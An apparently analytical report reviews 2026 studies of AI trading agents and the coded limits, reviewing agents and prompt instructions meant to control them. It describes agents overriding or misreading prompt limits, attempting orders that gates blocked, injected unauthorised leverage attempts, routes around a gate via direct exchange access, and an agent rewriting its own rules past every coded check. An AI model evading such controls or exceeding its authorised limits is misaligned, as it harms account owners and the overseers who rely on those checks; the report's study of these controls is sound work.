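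Using a different model as the reviewer won't help much if it receives only the trader's account. Qu and Chen found that agents' portfolios often did not follow from their own stated analysis, both in the simulated year and in four weeks of live trading with pretend money. A reviewer that reads a persuasive explanation may approve a trade that the explanation doesn't support. The risk team in TradingAgents is exposed to this problem because it works partly from the trader's report. Lejmi's risk manager was less exposed because it received the size, entry price and age of every open position directly from the simulator.

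When Claudius, the shopkeeper, held a vote on what to name the manager, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius believed it. A manager that relied on Claudius for the vote count would have been misled too, whichever model it ran on. To catch the error, it would have needed access to the votes themselves.

The reviewer's goals also matter. Seymour Cash had to approve spending and meet a revenue target, a combination the Basel Committee's rules forbid for human risk officers. Removing the target would be easy, but Lejmi's results suggest that separating the reviewer's reward from the trader's is not enough. The desk with fully separate rewards did worst, and the largest improvement came from changing what the quoter was rewarded for. A firm that adds a reviewing agent should therefore also penalize the trading agent for its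 losses.

The trading side must also have no influence over the reviewer's settings. In TradingGroup, the stop-loss module multiplies a share's recent volatility by a number that depends on the current trading style. If daily volatility is 2% and the number is 2, the module sells after a 4% loss. Another agent chooses the style, partly based on recent profits. That agent can therefore loosen the stop by changing the style, even though the module enforces whatever threshold it receives. JPMorgan's traders were similarly able to take more risk within their limits when the bank adopted a new VaR model.

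Researchers could test these differences with little effort using Anthropic's records. The manager ruled on more than 900 requests for lenient treatment. Researchers could put the same requests to a manager that runs on another model, one with no sales target, and one that can see each customer's history, then compare how many each approves. People would have to decide separately which requests deserved approval, since a manager that refused everything would also look strict. The test would cover only single decisions, because a stricter manager would probably have changed what Claudius asked for next.

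## Do limits enforced in code hold AI trading agents?

A reviewing agent may repeat the trading agent's mistakes, but a limit in ordinary code applies the same test to every order, however persuasive the reasoning behind it. Tests and live trading in 2026 suggest that such limits stop the orders they are written to stop, and are more reliable than written instructions to an agent. But agents lost a lot of money while staying within their limits, and a check on orders can't place an order that an agent should have sent but didn't.

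### Two fleets of trading agents

The most detailed evidence comes from DX Research Group (DXRG), a laboratory that builds platforms on which people set up AI agents to trade for them. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, describe two of its fleets over about six months:

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 8 June to 15 August 2026 |
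| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599, with 91 to 117 active at a time |
| What they traded | 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies that usually start as jokes | About 100 perpetuals, futures contracts that never expire |
| Money | Real, about 5,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether | Mostly simulated, $10,000 per account at live prices |

In both fleets, nearly all the agents ran on Qwen language models. Each user set five sliders from 1 to 5 for how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large to trade, how long to hold and how widely to diversify. The user could also describe a strategy in words.

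An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), explains which of Terminal Pro's controls were real limits. Code rejected any trade that was too large, strayed too far from the expected price or involved a token not on the approved list. The agent could swap tokens but could not withdraw money or change its own settings. The sliders were weaker because they only changed the prompt, the text that the model read before each decision.

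DXRG reports that 99.9% of Terminal Pro's valid transactions went through. That figure counts only trades that had passed the checks, so it doesn't show how often the agents tried to exceed their limits.

Neither fleet traded well. Only 16% of the Terminal Pro accounts finished with a profit. The DXAP fleet lost $217,000 in its first seven weeks. Its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades in a four-day sample, against 50% for comparable human customers of the same exchange. When agents lose money on average, almost any limit that makes them trade less will improve their results, so the record can't show what a limit would cost a profitable agent.

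### Leverage that ignored volatility

The DXAP agents could borrow, and their leverage depended mostly on how the user had set them up. Each step up the risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage, or 1.7 more from the lowest setting to the highest. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. If a user named a leverage in the written strategy, the agent usually followed it closely.

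Market conditions made almost no difference. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had been moving in the previous 24 hours. Median leverage was 5.0 in all six, although volatility in the wildest group was 5.7 times that in the calmest:

| | Calmest group | Wildest group |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price move | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5.0 | 5.0 |
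| Median position | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Typical daily move, as a share of the collateral | 7.5% | 43% |
| Positions liquidated | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median return | −0.11% | −0.98% |

The daily figures assume that each hour's move is independent of the last. In a liquidation, the exchange forcibly closes a leveraged position once losses have used up nearly all of its collateral.

A fixed leverage cap of 5 would have allowed the median trade in every group, but agents in the most volatile group would have needed leverage of about 0.9 to carry as little risk as those in the least volatile group. The limit has to fall as volatility rises, so Barton and colleagues recommend building that calculation into the tool that places orders instead of asking the agent to do it.

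Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of the gross losses. Of the liquidated positions, 128 (62%) belonged to agents that followed a momentum strategy, which buys what has recently risen, and had the trading-frequency slider at 5. These agents held about 11% of all positions, and about 18% of their positions were liquidated, compared with 1.4% of all others. Momentum agents with lower frequency settings held 411 positions and had no liquidations.

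A firm could forbid that combination when an agent is set up, which would be simpler than judging each trade. But that rule might not have prevented all 128 liquidations. Users chose their own settings, and those who picked this combination may have wanted to gamble. Some would probably have found another way.

DXRG also tested whether a small language model could learn to spot dangerous orders. When it could flag a tenth of all orders, it caught 71 of the 205 that ended in liquidation. A simpler model using 25 measured features caught 57. The language model helped only if its input included the order as well as the market conditions, so it would have to run after the agent had chosen a trade. It is also too imprecise to act as a veto, since it would have blocked about 570 orders that did not end in liquidation. Reducing the position or reviewing the order again would be a more sensible response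 to its warnings.

### What happens when the limit is an instruction?

DXRG tried to make the DXAP agents more careful by telling them to calculate, before each trade, how far the price could move before the exchange liquidated the position. The agents did so for only 45% of new positions, and they chose the same sizes whether or not they did. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of positions with a stated distance, compared with 1.2% of those without one. The instruction probably didn't cause the extra liquidations. Barton and colleagues think agents were more likely to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

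A user's written strategy can also conflict with the slider that sets trading frequency. In the DXAP fleet, the strategy routinely overrode the slider, and agents traded far more often than their users had set. In Terminal Pro, the slider constrained agents more. At its lowest setting, agents with an insistent written strategy traded on 3.95% of their turns instead of 1.51%, still far below the 16.8% at the highest setting. Terminal Pro's slider was only part of the prompt, so the difference was in how strongly the model weighed two pieces of text, and the slider was not a firm limit in either system.

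The wording of the prompt mattered too. While preparing Terminal Pro, the researchers moved a sentence about the 2.3% trading fee from the eighth paragraph of the prompt to the first. The share of the agents' reasoning that mentioned the fee rose from 3% to 74%. In another version, they suggested how often agents at each activity level should hold back from trading. The agents treated the suggestions as targets, and those at the highest level traded less often than those in the middle.

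Barton and colleagues saw the same thing with position sizes. "Allocate up to 33%" was meant as a maximum, but some agents treated it as a target and kept trading to bring each holding back to a third. A 33% cap in code would have blocked anything larger and left smaller positions alone.

Agents also responded to information that wasn't an instruction. The DXAP prompt listed the three contracts that had risen most. Agents bought the third-ranked contract 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was similar but not listed. Leaving a contract off the list therefore discourages agents from trading it, but only a check on orders can prevent them from doing so.

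The clearest comparison of an instruction with a coded limit is a simulation. Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TradeGauntlet*, asked two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to act as market makers. Some agents received a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct. Some had to send their orders through a gate, a program that rejected orders breaking any of several rules. The only misconduct that the researchers' monitoring detected was self-matching, in which an agent's new order trades with one of its own earlier orders. For Sonnet, the results were:

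| Controls | Sessions with a self-match | Average lots both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Reminder | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Gate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Reminder and gate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

So the reminder did help Sonnet. Haiku rarely matched its own orders even without it, and the reminder cut Haiku's trading by about a fifth with no detectable benefit.

The gate's perfect score was inevitable because it rejected exactly the orders that would have counted as self-matches. Sonnet still attempted 16 of them. A manager who looked only at completed trades would conclude that the agent had learned to avoid self-matches, when the gate had blocked them.

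The gate also reduced Sonnet's trading by about 15%, mostly for reasons unrelated to self-matches. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a rule against quoting at more than two prices on the same side of the market. A gate that blocked only self-matches would probably have reduced trading much less. Firms should count rejections by rule to see which limits stop harmful orders and which mainly block harmless ones.

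### Automatic exits

The most useful control in the DXAP record was a rule that closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Barton and colleagues compared this rule with the agents' own exits, position by position, and found that it improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. About 60% of that improvement came from the 205 liquidated positions, where the rule saved an average of 7.17 points each. It improved the rest by an average of 0.17 points.

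An officer with reduce-only authority could impose this rule, because both of its orders only close a position. The rule wouldn't have made the fleet profitable, since even the best of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried lost an average of about 0.1% per position. But it shows that taking one decision away from the agents can prevent large losses without restricting what they buy.

Part of the gain came from selling winners in time. In 43% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, yet almost half of those positions closed at a loss.

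The rule protects a position only if the exit orders are in place. In one 48-hour period, the system opened 35 positions and then, because of a technical error, failed to attach exit orders to 24 of them. Barton and colleagues want a single order that either opens the position and attaches its exit or does nothing. A gate can enforce this by rejecting any opening order that arrives without its exit.

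All the DXAP results are less certain because most of the money was simulated. The simulated accounts always traded at the current market price, which makes the exit rule look better than it should, because a stop-loss would work less well in a falling market with few buyers. They also paid no funding, the regular payments between holders of long and short perpetuals. The simulation liquidated positions at about twice the loss that the real exchange would have tolerated. Real accounts would have been liquidated sooner and more often, so the results probably understate the exit rule's value in this respect.

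These results call for caution because DXRG was studying its own platforms and has retracted three earlier findings from this research. However, a laboratory trying to advertise its agents would be unlikely to choose these results.

### How can drawdowns collapse while most attacks get through?

Borjigin and colleagues tested Survivability-Aware Execution, their program for clamping and blocking orders, on prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum perpetuals from September to December 2025. They added attempts to do things the account's owner had not authorised, such as using too much leverage, to the strategy's normal orders. A real agent might make such attempts after reading a malicious instruction or installing a compromised add-on.

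| Version | Maximum drawdown | Unauthorised attempts that got through |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 46.4% | 100% |
| Fixed limits and a stop-loss | 11.8% | 88% |
| Limits that tighten in volatile markets or after losses | 3.3% | 76% |
| Full version, which also tightens when it distrusts the agent's software | 3.2% | 73% |

The second column counts attempts regardless of size, while drawdown depends on how much money was at stake. Suppose 100 harmful orders would each lose $1,000. If the program blocks 27 and shrinks the other 73 to a twentieth of their size, 73% still get through, but the total loss falls from $100,000 to $3,650. By the paper's estimate, unauthorised actions accounted for 65% of losses without the program and 2% with it.

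The high success rate was also partly a choice, because when tuning the program the researchers accepted settings that let through up to 80% of the attempts, as long as it rarely blocked legitimate orders. Borjigin and colleagues explain that the program usually caught plain violations, such as excessive leverage. Most of the remaining attempts were ambiguous, including orders that met the written limits but were harmful in the circumstances, and the program tended to shrink these instead of blocking them. It is not entirely clear how the paper counts orders shrunk to within every limit, since by its formal definition they should not be successes for the attacker.

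Ordinary fixed limits achieved about 80% of the improvement in drawdown, so the more elaborate features added much less than the total improvement. The underlying strategy also lost money in every version for which the paper gives an average return, so trading smaller amounts would in itself have reduced its losses.

The average return reported for the full version, repeated every 15 minutes for three months, comes to a loss of about 16%, but the account reportedly never fell more than 3.2% from its peak. These figures are inconsistent, so at least one is probably wrong or measured differently.

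Three of the five researchers work for the trading company True Trading, and the paper offers the program as an add-on that other people's agents can install. An independent test on a profitable strategy would be more convincing.

### Five checks for a prediction-market agent

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe Raven-Agent, which bets on Polymarket. A language model estimates how likely an event is, and ordinary code decides which bets to make and how large they should be. Before any order goes out, more code applies five limits:

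- a cap on the size of a single trade
- a cap on the total of all open positions
- a cap on positions that depend on the same event
- a stop-loss that closes a position after it has lost a fixed fraction of its cost
- a halt on new positions once the account's drawdown passes a threshold

None of these can open a position, so together they give the code roughly the powers of a reduce-only officer.

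The researchers replayed 58 of the agent's past forecasts as $10 bets, which lost $62 in total. With Raven-Agent's filters and limits, 42 bets remained and the loss fell to $20, so the 16 rejected bets had lost $42 of the $160 staked on them. That is encouraging, but with so few bets it could easily be luck. The paper's headline return of 15.9% came from the same 42 bets with larger stakes on the more promising ones, so it mostly reflects how the bets were sized. The replay also held every bet to the end, so it never tested the stop-loss.

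Wang and colleagues justify putting the limits in code by citing an earlier trial, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They say that only the coded limits held in that trial and that the models "frequently ignored" risk guidance in their prompts. Six language models each received $10,000 of real money to trade on the prediction market Kalshi. Code stopped each model from putting more than 15% of its account into one market or spending money it didn't have, and the prompts added advice on position sizes and risk. After 57 days, the models had lost between 16% and 31%.

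The original study doesn't support the claim about prompts, because Zhang and colleagues never measured how often the models followed the advice. They describe bad habits, such as holding losing positions and making large bets on unfamiliar subjects, some of which may have gone against the advice. But a model could follow good advice on risk and still lose because its forecasts were wrong. The least accurate of the six won only 15% of the bets it held to the end. DXRG's record and the TradeGauntlet simulation are better evidence that instructions are unreliable.

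*Prediction Arena* reports that on 11 February, one model's account fell by 9% in about five hours because several related bets lost together. A coded cap of 15% per market doesn't prevent this, since an agent can put 90% of its account into six markets that all depend on similar weather. Raven-Agent's cap on each event would help if the code recognised that the bets were related.

The same problem can arise between agents. On the third day of Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. The agents couldn't communicate, but they ran on the same model and saw the same prices, and each purchase made the token look more popular to the other agents. Limits on individual accounts aren't designed to stop this kind of collective buying. Preventing it would take something like a budget shared across all the agents.

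### Every order has to pass the check

All these limits work only if the agent has no other way to trade. An agent that has the password to the firm's exchange account can send orders directly and bypass the gate, so a firm should give that password only to the gate. Borjigin and colleagues say that many trading agents do connect straight to the exchange. In Terminal Pro, by contrast, the agents' money sat in accounts whose own code restricted what the agents could do, and in *Prediction Arena* the models could use only a short list of approved tools.

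Where a system has both coded limits and a reviewing agent, it makes sense to run the code first. In *AgenticAITA* (2026), a trade must pass four fixed checks before it reaches the risk manager's language model, so the trading agent can't argue its way past them. The risk manager can still reject a trade that passes, so it can add to the limits but not relax them.

But a gate can check only the orders it receives. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that traded a simulated account at live prices and revised its strategies each night. Every order had to pass limits on its value and on the number of trades per day. The value limits never blocked an order to close an option position, because the designers didn't want the gate to trap anyone in a losing trade.

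In the most instructive failure, four strategies sat in draft for days, so the system wasn't monitoring them and their stop-losses were never active. The gate couldn't catch this because there was no bad order to refuse. Every screen looked normal, and the operator found the problem by hand. The designers then added a permanent "not monitored" label. The missing exits in the DXAP fleet were a similar failure, and a firm can look for both by regularly comparing its open positions with the protective orders that should exist.

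*AllPath* also shows that an agent can revise its own rules in ways that pass every coded check but that its owner doesn't want. The checks let the agent change the reasons and conditions for a trade, but not its own permission to trade without approval. For two and a half weeks the operator reviewed each revision, approving four and rejecting two that had passed every check. For the next five weeks, revisions took effect automatically. The agent made 56, and the code rejected none. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules that the agent had added, typically after eight days. Those removals reflected one person's judgement about the market, so they don't prove that the rules were bad.

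Nearly all this evidence comes from simulated trading or small accounts. *Agentic Quantitative Trading*, a survey by Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026), finds that complete trading systems still rarely include risk control, and that most research on how agents execute orders relies on past prices or dry runs. How well a gate would work for a large fund, whose own orders move prices, is largely untested.

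### Regulators and AI trading agents

Nandi and colleagues note that some brokers already let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. The American and European rules on order checks still apply when a language model chooses the trades, and ESMA mentions AI-generated signals in its 2026 guidance.

Supervisors also expect banks to test their models. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that this approach suits AI agents badly because it relies on testing a model before use and then reviewing it periodically. An agent like the one in *AllPath*, which made 56 changes to its strategies in five weeks, could be trading by quite different rules at the next review. The paper reported in December 2025 that several American agencies, including the SEC and FINRA, were discussing how to supervise AI, but that no comprehensive rules yet existed.

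Kurshan and colleagues propose four layers of supervision. A program beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds, much like the gates described above. The firm would oversee all its models together, regulators would run their own agents to look for dangerous patterns across firms, and independent auditors would check the rest. A gate inside one firm can't detect a pattern spread across many firms. If the 1,544 accounts that bought the same token had belonged to hundreds of different firms, each firm would have seen only a few ordinary purchases.
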